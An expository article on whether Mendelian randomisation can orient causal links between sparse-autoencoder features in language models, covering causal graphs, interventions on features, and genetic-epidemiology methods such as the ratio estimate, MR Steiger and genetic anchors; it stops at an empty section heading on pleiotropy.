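# Can the logic of Mendelian randomisation orient causal links between a model's internal features?

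## Why correlations between features do not show direction

A language model computes many intermediate numbers to predict the next word of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how those numbers produce the model's behaviour. Much of the work involves breaking them down into features, which are quantities that track something recognisable in the text, such as a mention of France or a request for something dangerous. Two features often rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, but this correlation alone does not show whether the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or both depend on something else in the network.

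Genetic epidemiologists have the same difficulty with human traits and diseases. One of their tools for it is Mendelian randomisation, which uses the random inheritance of gene variants as a source of outside variation. An experimenter can create random variation inside a neural network at will, so the method's logic is attractive to borrow. Judging whether it applies there requires some vocabulary from interpretability and the theory of causal graphs.

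### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Language models compute in layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the process as a recursion: $a^{(0)}$ is the input, and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ for each later layer, up to the output. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a prompt. At each layer and token position (a token is a word or a fragment of one), they form a vector, typically with thousands of entries. The same prompt always yields the same activations, so when two quantities inside a network correlate, the variation behind the correlation comes from the choice of prompts.

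A feature is a direction or a unit in the activations, which researchers treat as a variable with a value on each prompt. The unit can be a single neuron, which is one entry of the activation vector. Researchers usually consider single neurons a poor choice because of superposition, in which a model encodes more features than its representation space has dimensions (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026). The features then have to overlap. A direction, which is a weighted combination of many entries, can pick out one of the overlapping features even when no single entry does.

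The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give its usual form. For an activation vector $x$,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

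The first equation encodes $x$ as a much longer list $z$ of non-negative feature values. The second rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is feature $j$'s direction $d_j$, and $z_j$ measures how strongly the feature is active on the current token. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises total activity, so most features are zero on most tokens. The reconstruction is never perfect, so a full account of $x$ includes both the active features and an error term $x-\hat{x}$.

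Nourbakhsh and colleagues worked with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer for two small open models from Google, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. An SAE of the larger size has about two billion pairs of features, and the correlation for any pair is easy to compute.

### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

A causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph), joins variables by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Statisticians use it because it implies certain independences in the data, and three small patterns are enough to work them out.

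Suppose that feature $A$, which tracks mentions of Paris, drives a feature $B$ for France, and that $B$ drives a feature $C$ for the French language. This chain, $A \to B \to C$, makes $A$ and $C$ correlate. But among prompts where $B$ has the same value, knowing $A$ doesn't help predict $C$. That is, $A$ and $C$ are independent given $B$. A fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, produces the same pattern, because the whole connection between $A$ and $C$ again runs through $B$.

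A collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, shows the opposite pattern. Suppose $B$ is a refusal feature that activates when a prompt asks about explosives ($A$) or somebody's home address ($C$). If the two kinds of request occur independently, $A$ and $C$ are uncorrelated over all prompts. But they are dependent among prompts where the refusal feature is active, because a prompt in that group that isn't about explosives is more likely to be about a home address.

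The general rule is called d-separation. A path is any sequence of links between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set $S$ of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $S$, or a collider that is not in $S$ and has no direct or indirect effects in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, it d-separates them, and $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $S$ in any data the graph can generate.

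Chain and fork match in more than their independences. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show this with nothing more than Bayes' law. The chain's parameters are $P(a)$, $P(b\mid a)$ and $P(c\mid b)$, and

$$P(a)\,P(b\mid a)\,P(c\mid b) = P(b)\,P(a\mid b)\,P(c\mid b).$$

The right-hand side is the fork. We can use any parameters that fit the chain to compute parameters for the fork that fit just as well, and applying the same law again gives the reversed chain $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$. The collider is not in this group because it requires $P(b\mid a,c)$, which the other parameter sets do not determine.

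Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, and all the graphs equivalent to one another form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl's theorem makes it possible to check equivalence from the graphs alone. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (the same pairs of variables are linked, in either direction) and the same colliders with unlinked parents. Later texts call these the skeleton and the v-structures. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits Frydenberg with the result.

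By the theorem, the graphs $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$ are equivalent because they have the same single link and no collider, so a larger sample of prompts cannot separate them. With more variables, the equivalence class can contain a single graph or a very large number. If $A$ and $C$ are independent of each other and both depend on $B$, the only graph over these three variables that fits is the collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$. If ten features are all adjacent to one another, no collider has unlinked parents, and all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ graphs that arise from putting the ten in a causal order are equivalent. Such dense dependence is reasonable to expect among features of a network in which nearly everything in one layer feeds into nearly everything in the next.

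### Faithfulness

Reading a graph off data needs one more assumption, because d-separation only runs from graph to data. It guarantees that certain independences will appear. It does not guarantee that no others will. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data is one that the graph implies. (Verma and Pearl's own term for a distribution of this kind is "dag-isomorphic".)

One variable can influence another without the two being correlated, because effects along different routes can cancel. Let $M = 0.5X$ plus noise and $Y = 0.3X - 0.6M$ plus noise. The direct effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $+0.3$ and the effect through $M$ is $-0.3$, so $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. Verma and Pearl cite an argument by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that such exact cancellations have probability zero under reasonable assumptions, roughly because the coefficients would have to take precise values.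 The argument is weaker for a neural network, whose weights come from an optimisation process that may well favour routes that offset each other.

Determinism causes a second kind of failure, which does not depend on coincidence. Suppose $A \to B \to C$, where $B$ is an exact function of $A$, and $C$ depends on $B$ and on other things. Given $B$, the variables $A$ and $C$ are independent, as in any chain. But given $A$, $B$ cannot vary, so $B$ and $C$ are independent too. The recovery algorithm that Verma and Pearl describe removes the link between two variables if it finds any set that makes them independent. Here it would remove both $A$–$C$ and $B$–$C$, leaving $C$ unconnected to its cause, $B$. Verma and Pearl warn that their models do not fully cover deterministic nodes. A network's activations are deterministic functions of earlier activations, so anyone who runs a graph-learning algorithm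 on features is relying on whatever the chosen features leave out to act as noise.

### Three models behind one correlation

The following three models illustrate the ambiguity numerically. In each, two features $X$ and $Y$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and every noise term is Gaussian and independent of everything else on the right-hand side of its equation.

In model 1, $X$ drives $Y$: $Y = 0.6X + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.6. Model 2 is the mirror image, $X = 0.6Y + \varepsilon$, again with noise of variance 0.64 and again with a covariance of 0.6. In model 3 neither drives the other. An unrecorded variable $U$, also of variance 1, influences both:

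$$X = 0.75\,U + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = 0.8\,U + \varepsilon_Y,$$

with noise variances $1 - 0.5625 = 0.4375$ and $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. The covariance is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

Means, variances and covariance completely determine a two-variable Gaussian distribution, so the three models generate the same distribution of $X$ and $Y$. No statistic computed from observed values of $X$ and $Y$ can therefore distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when someone sets one of the variables from outside.

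| | Model 1: X drives Y | Model 2: Y drives X | Model 3: hidden U drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Y on prompts where X happens to be 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average Y when an experimenter sets X to 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average X when an experimenter sets Y to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 are Markov equivalent. Model 3 has the same distribution over the recorded variables, but the term does not strictly apply to it, because its graph contains a third variable and Markov equivalence compares graphs over the same variables. Verma and Pearl separately treat graphs in which only some variables are observable, which they call embedded causal models, and give a test for when two such models are equivalent over their observable variables.

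$U$ is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences both variables under study. Its loadings need not be 0.75 and 0.8, since any two loadings of size at most 1 whose product is 0.6 would fit equally well. Models that combine a direct effect with a hidden cause can fit too. Take $X = 0.8U + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = -0.2X + U + \varepsilon_Y$, with noise variances 0.36 and 0.28. Both variables again have variance 1, and the covariance is $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$. In this model, raising $X$ lowers $Y$ even though the two are positively correlated, so the correlation determines neither the direction of the effect nor its sign.

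Hidden common causes also weaken the one kind of pattern that seemed to show direction. When $A$ and $C$ are independent of each other but each is statistically dependent on $B$, the arrowheads at $B$ still rule out $B$ as a cause of $A$. They no longer show that $A$ causes $B$, because a hidden common cause of $A$ and $B$ would produce the same pattern. Verma and Pearl therefore distinguish a genuine cause, which is a cause in every model consistent with the data, from a potential cause, which is a cause in some of those models and an effect in none.

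Stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution can sometimes identify the direction. Suppose $Y = 0.6X + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$ and at least one of the two is not Gaussian. Regressing $X$ on $Y$ then leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with $Y$ but not independent of it, and this asymmetry reveals the direction. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) cites such results for non-Gaussian and nonlinear models by Shimizu, Hoyer, Peters and their co-authors. SAE features look promising for these methods because a variable that is zero on most tokens is far from Gaussian. However, the methods in their basic form assume that there is no hidden common cause, and two features that depend on the same earlier activations have one by construction.

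### Ways of intervening on a feature

An intervention changes how a variable gets its value. A hard intervention cuts the variable off from its causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as replacing the variable's mechanism with a constant. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with a different one, which may still depend on the causes. In Yang and colleagues' examples from biology, deleting a gene is intended as a hard intervention, while RNA interference is soft because it often reduces a gene's expression only modestly.

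For an SAE feature, the common interventions are variants of one edit. To move feature $j$ from its present value $z_j$ to a target value $\tau$, the experimenter adds the difference along the feature's direction,

$$x' = x + (\tau - z_j)\,d_j,$$

and lets the rest of the network run on from $x'$. Because the edit adds only a difference, the contributions of the other features and the SAE's error term stay as they were.

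Ablation sets $\tau$ to zero or to the feature's average value. Steering adds a chosen amount of the feature's direction, so that $\tau = z_j + c$. An interchange intervention sets $\tau$ to the feature's value on another prompt, called the donor prompt. It is a form of activation patching, a looser term for overwriting inside a network. Ablation and interchange are hard interventions on the feature, since its new value no longer depends on the current prompt. Steering by a constant is a soft intervention, since the feature still varies with the prompt but is shifted by $c$. Geiger and colleagues also note that an interchange intervention uses values that the network produces on some input, while steering can move activations to values that no input would produce.

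### How well correlation predicts the effect of an edit

Joshi and colleagues sort questions about a model's internals using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung holds questions of association (does $A$ correlate with $B$?), the next holds questions of intervention (does changing $A$ change $B$?), and the top holds counterfactuals about a particular case (for this input, would changing $A$ have changed $B$?). Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, one can decode refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, since earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, similarly classes the joint activation of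 features as weak evidence for a claim about mechanism.

Experiments suggest that, in practice, features that correlate with an outcome do not usually influence it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features to predict when Gemma 3 would get a multiple-choice question wrong, across eight datasets. At the last token of the prompt, the classifiers scored a mean AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then filtered out features that mainly tracked the format of the question or the letter of the answer, and edited 55 of the remaining features one at a time. Editing them at the question and answer-option tokens turned a wrong answer into a right one in 0.189% of the cases where the model had started out wrong, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features. The selected features therefore had more influence than random ones at those tokens,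 but they hardly ever changed the answer. At the last token, editing the selected features moved the model's preference between right and wrong answers less than editing random ones did.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares two ways of predicting an ablation's effect, using four pairs of model and SAE. One is a linear probe, a regression of the model's output on the feature's value across prompts. The other is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the activations, which anyone with access to the weights can compute. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance, presumably in part because a probe that looks only at the last token predicts no change for a feature that never fires there. In one example,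 chosen after the main analysis, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a correlational score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

They also prove that a better score does not solve the problem. Let $F$ be the function from activations to output. Natural prompts show $F$ only at the activations they produce, and the differences between those activations span some subspace $V$. Choose a vector $\zeta$ orthogonal to $V$ and define $F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$, where $x_1$ is any activation that does occur. $F_\zeta$ and $F$ agree on every natural prompt, so every correlation, probe and ranking is the same for both. But for an edit whose average is $\bar{u}$, the predicted first-order effect differs by $\bar{u}^\top\zeta$. If $\bar{u}$ points even slightly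 outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ makes that difference arbitrarily large, in either direction. This obstacle is separate from Markov equivalence, which leaves the direction of arrows in doubt, because the observed data fail to determine the size or sign of an edit's effect even when the arrow from activations to output is given.

Both of these studies measured a feature's effect on the model's output. Measuring one feature's effect on another is harder in one respect, because either feature could influence the other, or neither could, whereas an output cannot influence the activations that produced it. The network's fixed computation graph, which specifies which quantities are computed from which, rules out some of these possibilities in advance.

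### The question for randomised changes

Randomised changes inside a model could provide the evidence of direction that correlations lack. In the example with the correlation of 0.6, a random change to $X$, made independently of the prompt, would change $Y$ under model 1 but not under models 2 or 3. A random change to $Y$ would then distinguish model 2 from model 3. Neural networks seem better suited to such experiments than almost any other system. Geiger and colleagues note that, unlike with weather, brains or economies, researchers can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables with perfect precision.

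A feature is a direction across thousands of a model's activations, usually learned by a second network, and an intervention along that direction may change more than the intended feature. Epidemiologists face a similar problem, and they are also more constrained because they can seldom alter a person's cholesterol or body weight at random for decades. They have had to look for random changes that already occur naturally.

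## How a randomly inherited gene variant decides direction

Human inheritance provides changes of this kind. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and chance determines which of a parent's own two copies goes into each egg or sperm cell. Many genes have several common versions, or variants, and some variants raise or lower a trait such as blood cholesterol by a modest amount for life. Inheriting one of these variants is like being randomly assigned to slightly higher or lower cholesterol, and Mendelian randomisation (MR) treats that assignment as a natural experiment.

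The timing matters as well as the randomness. A disease that appears at 60 cannot change a variant inherited at conception, and neither can smoking, diet or income. So if carriers of a cholesterol-lowering variant get a disease more often than other people, the disease cannot be the reason they carry the variant.

### Cholesterol and cancer

The idea goes back to the question of why many studies had found more cancer among people with low cholesterol. Low cholesterol might promote tumours, undetected tumours might lower cholesterol, or something else, such as smoking, might affect both. In 1986 Martijn Katan suggested testing these explanations with the gene for apolipoprotein E, a protein that helps clear cholesterol-carrying particles from the blood. The gene has three common variants, E2, E3 and E4, and average cholesterol rises from E2 to E4. If low cholesterol causes cancer, carriers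 of E2 should get more cancer than carriers of E4. Under the other two explanations, cancer should be about equally common in both groups.

Trompet, Jukema and colleagues (2009), with Katan as a co-author, eventually ran this test in *ApoE genotype, plasma cholesterol, and cancer*. They followed the placebo group of a drug trial, 2,913 people aged 70 to 82, for about three years, and 199 of them developed cancer. The third of participants with the lowest cholesterol developed cancer at 1.9 times the rate of the third with the highest. Carriers of E2 had 9% lower cholesterol than carriers of E4, but their cancer rate was about 0.9 times that of E4 carriers (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.5).

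In the same data, sex, smoking, alcohol use, diabetes and high blood pressure all differed between people with low and high cholesterol. Because genotype is inherited at random, none of them differed significantly between the genotypes.

However, the result is weaker than it looks. The outer thirds were at least 0.8 mmol/L of cholesterol apart, while the genotypes differed by only about 0.5. If cancer risk changes smoothly with cholesterol, even a fully causal relationship would produce a ratio of at most about 1.5 between the genotypes, which the confidence interval hardly excludes. Trompet and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low power, a common problem in MR because most variants shift a trait only slightly.

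### The three instrument assumptions

Most MR studies treat the variant as an instrument, a concept from econometrics. Call the variant $Z$, the supposed cause $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Woolf and Burgess (2025), in *The role of estimation in Mendelian randomization*, list three assumptions:

1. Relevance: $Z$ is associated with $X$.
2. Independence: no confounding path connects $Z$ and $Y$, so nothing influences both of them.
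3. Exclusion: $Z$ can affect $Y$ only through $X$.

Researchers can check relevance directly by comparing $X$ between carriers and non-carriers. Random inheritance supports independence, though not perfectly. A child inherits variants from its parents at random, but across a population some variants are more common in some ancestral groups, and those groups may also differ in diet or medical care. Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together, so $Z$ may be correlated with a nearby variant that has its own effects.

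Random inheritance doesn't support the exclusion assumption, because it determines only who carries a variant, not what the variant does in the body. For example, Katan's proposal used variants that affect more than one type of cholesterol. In Trompet and colleagues' data, E2 carriers had less LDL cholesterol but more HDL cholesterol, so a difference in disease between E2 and E4 carriers could come from either.

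Woolf and Burgess compare MR to a trial that randomises encouragement. Suppose researchers randomly offer some smokers social support for quitting. They don't control how much anybody smokes, but if the group offered support ends up healthier, and support affects health only by reducing smoking, then smoking must harm health. Comparing the two groups is enough to show this, because if $X$ affects nobody's $Y$ and the instrument is valid, $Z$ and $Y$ will be unassociated, whatever the shape of the relationships between the variables.

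Measuring the size of the effect takes more assumptions. A variant shifts a trait from conception onwards, by an amount that probably differs from person to person, while a drug shifts it for a few years in middle age. Predicting the drug's effect from the variant's requires that both change the trait in equivalent ways, an assumption epidemiologists call gene–environment equivalence. It can also be unclear which variable the variant changes. Woolf and Burgess give the example of variants that affect interleukin-6 signalling, a part of the immune response that researchers cannot practically measure inside living patients' cells. Studies can instead measure C-reactive protein, a downstream marker of inflammation. An estimate "per unit of C-reactive protein" then describes the effect of the signalling, and C-reactive protein itself may do nothing. Woolf and Burgess therefore recommend MR for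 testing whether a cause exists, and advise against taking its numerical estimates literally.

### The ratio estimate

A small linear model shows how the instrument separates causation from confounding. Let $U$ be a hidden common cause, and let

$$X = 0.5Z + 0.6U + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = 0.4X + 0.7U + \varepsilon_Y.$$

$Z$ and $U$ are independent with variance 1, and noise variances of 0.39 for $X$ and 0.014 for $Y$ give those variables variance 1 too. $Z$ explains 25% of the variance in $X$, far more than a real variant would. The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 0.4.

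Regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives a slope equal to their covariance, which is $0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.82$. This is more than twice the true effect, because $U$ raises both variables. Now take the covariance of each variable with $Z$. For $X$ it is 0.5. For $Y$ it is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, with no contribution from $U$, since $U$ is independent of $Z$. Dividing one by the other recovers the true effect:

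$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{cov}(Z,X)} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4.$$

This is the ratio estimate. Epidemiologists can compute it without measuring $U$ or even knowing what it is. The two covariances can also come from different groups of people, so they can take one from a published genetic study of cholesterol and the other from a published genetic study of heart disease.

Suppose instead that $Y$ causes $X$, with $X = 0.5Z + 0.82Y + \varepsilon_X$, where $Y$ has variance 1 and is independent of $Z$. The regression slope is again 0.82, so ordinary data on $X$ and $Y$ look the same as before. But $Z$ changes only $X$, and $X$ does not affect $Y$, so the covariance of $Z$ and $Y$ is zero.

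The calculation relies heavily on exclusion. Adding a direct path of 0.1 from $Z$ to $Y$ in the original model raises the covariance of $Z$ and $Y$ from 0.2 to 0.3 and the ratio estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. With the same direct path and no effect of $X$ on $Y$, the estimate is 0.2.

| How the data arise | Regression slope of Y on X | Covariance of Z and Y | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y (effect 0.4), and U drives both | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
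| Y drives X | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| U drives both, with no effect either way | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| X drives Y, U drives both, and Z has a direct path of 0.1 to Y | 0.87 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| U drives both, and Z has a direct path of 0.1 to Y | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A larger sample doesn't correct the estimates in the last two rows. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The error equals the direct path divided by the instrument's effect on $X$, here $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so a small violation of exclusion causes a large error when the instrument is weak. If $Z$ moved $X$ by only 0.1, the same direct path would add 1.0 to the estimate.

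Adjusting for $X$ is not a reliable test of exclusion when $X$ and $Y$ have a hidden common cause, $U$. Without one, exclusion implies that $Z$ and $Y$ are independent among people with the same $X$. In the example, where $U$ is present, regressing $Y$ on $X$ and $Z$ together gives $Z$ a coefficient of −0.28, even though exclusion holds exactly. This happens because $X$ is a collider between $Z$ and $U$, so among people with equal $X$, those with a higher $Z$ must on average have a lower $U$. Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data*, raise this objection to the causal inference test, which uses such adjustments to decide direction. They also show that noisy measurement of $X$ can make the test give the wrong direction, and that larger samples then increase the statistical confidence in the wrong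 answer.

### One instrument tests one direction

An instrument $Z$ for $X$ can only provide evidence about whether $X$ affects $Y$. If $Z$ and $Y$ are associated and the assumptions hold, then $X$ affects $Y$. If they are not associated, $Y$ might affect $X$ or a common cause might affect both (the second and third rows of the table), so a null result is not evidence that $Y$ affects $X$.

The cancer study had this problem. The genotype result counted against an effect of cholesterol on cancer, but could not show whether tumours lower cholesterol or some other factor explains the association. Trompet and colleagues favoured the first explanation because adjusting for smoking, alcohol and other likely common causes reduced the ratio between the outer thirds only from 1.9 to 1.7. Cholesterol had also fallen further in people who were later diagnosed with cancer than in those who were not,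 by 0.23 against 0.13 mmol/L.

Testing whether $Y$ causes $X$ requires a separate instrument $W$ that affects $Y$ and can affect $X$ only through $Y$. Two-way (bidirectional) MR runs the tests in both directions. If $Z$ is associated with $Y$ but $W$ is not associated with $X$, the result supports $X \to Y$, and the opposite pattern supports $Y \to X$. If neither association appears, a common cause is the natural explanation for the correlation between $X$ and $Y$, as long as both tests had enough power to find an effect. If both appear, either the two variables influence each other or at least one instrument is invalid.

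In practice it is hard to know which variant belongs to which trait. Researchers often choose instruments by searching the genome for variants associated with a trait, and Xue and Pan (2020) explain in *Inferring causal direction between two traits in the presence of horizontal pleiotropy* why two-way MR can fail as a result. If $X$ drives $Y$, every variant that affects $X$ is also associated with $Y$. A large enough study of $Y$ will detect it, and a researcher may then use it as an instrument for $Y$. In the example above, the researcher would divide 0.5 by 0.2 and report that $Y$ has an effect of 2.5 on $X$, when the true effect is zero. If the study of $Y$ is large and the study of $X$ is small, the variant may show up only in the study of $Y$, and two-way MR can then find an effect only in the wrong direction.

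### Comparing correlations when there is only one variant

Sometimes researchers have a single variant $Z$ that is associated with both $X$ and $Y$, and don't know which one it affects first. The ordinary MR test can't tell them, because its p-value is the same whether they treat $Z$ as an instrument for $X$ or for $Y$. Hemani and colleagues proposed comparing the strengths of the two correlations. If $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, other influences on $Y$ weaken its correlation with $Z$, so $Z$ should correlate more strongly with $X$ than with $Y$. In the example the correlations are 0.5 and 0.2, which correctly points to $X \to Y$.

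The comparison uses a test by the statistician James Steiger, so the method is called MR Steiger. When the correlations $r_{ZX}$ and $r_{ZY}$ come from separate samples of $n_X$ and $n_Y$ people, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{F(|r_{ZX}|) - F(|r_{ZY}|)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_X-3} + \frac{1}{n_Y-3}}}, \qquad F(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The function $F$ makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal. With 1,000 people in each sample, correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 give $S \approx 7.7$, far more than chance would produce. A positive $S$ supports $X \to Y$ and a negative one supports $Y \to X$. Researchers accept a direction only if the ordinary MR test is also significant.

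The method can go wrong in at least four ways. One is measurement error. Noise in the measurement of $X$ weakens its correlation with $Z$. If the measured $X$ correlates with the true $X$ at less than 0.4, its correlation with $Z$ falls below $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the test gives the wrong direction, from $Y$ to $X$. Hemani and colleagues had this problem when they applied MR Steiger to 458 pairs of measurements, each consisting of a gene's activity and the chemical marking of nearby DNA. When they assumed both measurements were equally accurate, the marking was more often the cause, but the share of pairs in each direction changed considerably with the assumed accuracy of each measurement.

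A direct path from $Z$ to $Y$ can also reverse the inferred direction. In the example, a direct path of 0.4 raises the correlation between $Z$ and $Y$ to 0.52, slightly above the correlation of 0.5 between $Z$ and $X$.

Hidden common causes can do the same, even though they leave the ratio estimate intact. Xue and Pan give the exact condition. With a valid instrument, the correlation of $Z$ with $Y$ equals its correlation with $X$ multiplied by

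$$K = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(X)}{\mathrm{sd}(Y)},$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of $X$ on $Y$ and sd is the standard deviation. The comparison is right when $K$ lies between −1 and 1. Without a common cause this always holds, because $Y$ inherits the variation that comes through $X$ and adds some of its own. A common cause that pushes $Y$ against the effect of $X$ can cancel part of that variation. Keep $X$ as before but let $Y = X - 0.6U + \varepsilon_Y$, with noise of variance 0.17. $Y$ then has a standard deviation of 0.9, $K$ is 1.11, and $Z$ correlates with $Y$ at 0.56 but with $X$ at only 0.5. Hemani and colleagues found in simulations that such reversals are unlikely when $X$ and $Y$ share less than about 20% of their variance, and Xue and Pan expect most complex human traits to meet that condition.

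Finally, the test assumes that one variable causes the other. Suppose $X = 0.5Z + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = 0.2Z + \varepsilon_Y$, with independent noise. Neither variable affects the other, but the correlations with $Z$ are still 0.5 and 0.2 and the ratio estimate is still 0.4, so MR Steiger returns the same result, that $X$ causes $Y$.

### Anchors in a causal graph

Variants can also help to orient a graph with more than two traits. They serve as anchors, which are variables whose arrows may only point outwards. Howey, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian network analysis incorporating genetic anchors complements conventional Mendelian randomization approaches*, measured how much anchors help, using data on 5,654 British twins. They asked whether two fatty acids in the blood, EPA and DGLA, affect body mass index (BMI). Three single variants anchored the fatty acids, and a score that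 combined 39 other variants anchored BMI.

The team searched for the causal graph that best fitted the data, with a penalty for each arrow. They repeated the search on 1,000 bootstrap samples (participants redrawn at random with replacement) and counted how often each arrow appeared in each direction. The table shows how often the arrow ran from the fatty acid to BMI, as a share of the samples in which the two were linked.

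| Anchors in the analysis | DGLA → BMI | EPA → BMI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Fatty-acid variants only | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| BMI score only | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| None | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |

Without anchors, the inferred direction was no better than chance. Theory predicts this, because all graphs that link all three variables to one another are Markov equivalent. With an anchor, the two directions imply different correlations, which can be tested. If a variant affects DGLA and DGLA affects BMI, the variant and BMI are correlated. If BMI affects DGLA instead, DGLA is a collider between the variant and BMI, so the two are uncorrelated.

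In the row with only the BMI score, an instrument for BMI provided evidence for an arrow into BMI. This seems to contradict the rule that an instrument tests one direction, but it was possible because this kind of graph search assumes there are no hidden common causes. If the score doesn't correlate with DGLA, BMI probably doesn't drive DGLA. With common causes excluded by assumption, only an arrow from DGLA to BMI can then account for the correlation between them. Ordinary MR would not have determined whether DGLA affects BMI from this score alone.

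Howey and colleagues tested the effect of violating this assumption by simulating 1,000 datasets of 2,500 people for each setting. When there was no hidden common cause, graph search with an anchor for each variable detected true effects more often than two-way MR at the same false-positive rate. When there was a common cause unrelated to the variants, graph search sometimes found false effects, while MR remained reliable. When the variant also affected $Y$ through another route, both methods performed worse, and MR produced a very large number of false positives.

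The twin analysis is only suggestive evidence about fatty acids. The corresponding MR tests were barely significant, with p-values of 0.033 for DGLA and 0.0498 for EPA, and the analysis treated twins as unrelated people, which exaggerates significance. Two of the variants, one for each fatty acid, were also strongly correlated, so the exclusion assumption was doubtful. Howey and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration. The contrast between the rows with and without anchors is the more important result.

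*Learning Causal Biological Networks With the Principle of Mendelian Randomization* (Badsha and Fu, 2019) presents MRPC, a method for learning gene networks that uses genetic variants as anchors in a standard graph-learning algorithm. The method starts from the possible relationships between a variant $V$ and two traits $T_1$ and $T_2$, such as the activity levels of two genes. If variants affect traits but traits don't affect variants, and there are no hidden common causes, five patterns cover every case, up to swapping the trait labels.

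| Graph | Independences it implies |
|---|---|
| V → T₁, with T₂ unconnected | T₂ is independent of both V and T₁ |
| V → T₁ → T₂ | V and T₂ are independent given T₁ |
| V → T₁ ← T₂ | V and T₂ are independent, but not given T₁ |
| T₁ ← V → T₂ | T₁ and T₂ are independent given V |
| V → T₁ and V → T₂, with T₁ and T₂ linked | None |

MRPC first removes links between variables that test as independent, as the recovery algorithm described by Verma and Pearl does, and then orients the rest. It starts with links that involve a variant, pointing them away from the variant, and then orients the links that form colliders. For each remaining link, MRPC looks for three variables among which only that link lacks a direction, and compares the test results with the five patterns. If no pattern fits, the link stays undirected.

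In the last pattern of the table, the direction between the two traits cannot be determined, and hidden common causes can make a valid instrument produce this same pattern. In the worked example with $U$, no pair among $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ is independent, even given the third variable. MRPC would match these data to the last pattern and leave the link between $X$ and $Y$ undirected. The ratio still gives an estimate of the effect of $X$ on $Y$ from the same data because it relies on exclusion, which is assumed on biological grounds rather than inferred from the independences.

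MrDAG, a more recent Bayesian method by Verena Zuber and colleagues, combines the two approaches for several possible causes and several outcomes at once. It uses genetic associations to guard against hidden common causes, and learns the arrows among the causes and among the outcomes from data. The user sets the direction between the two groups in advance, since those arrows can only run from causes to outcomes.

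In another simulation, Howey and colleagues modelled a gene, alcohol consumption, a liver enzyme and liver cancer. In one scenario with only the gene as an anchor, the search chose a graph in which cancer caused drinking, because that graph, which had fewer arrows, scored better than the true one. Adding a constraint that forbade any arrows out of cancer corrected the error.

### Pleiotropy and the replies to it

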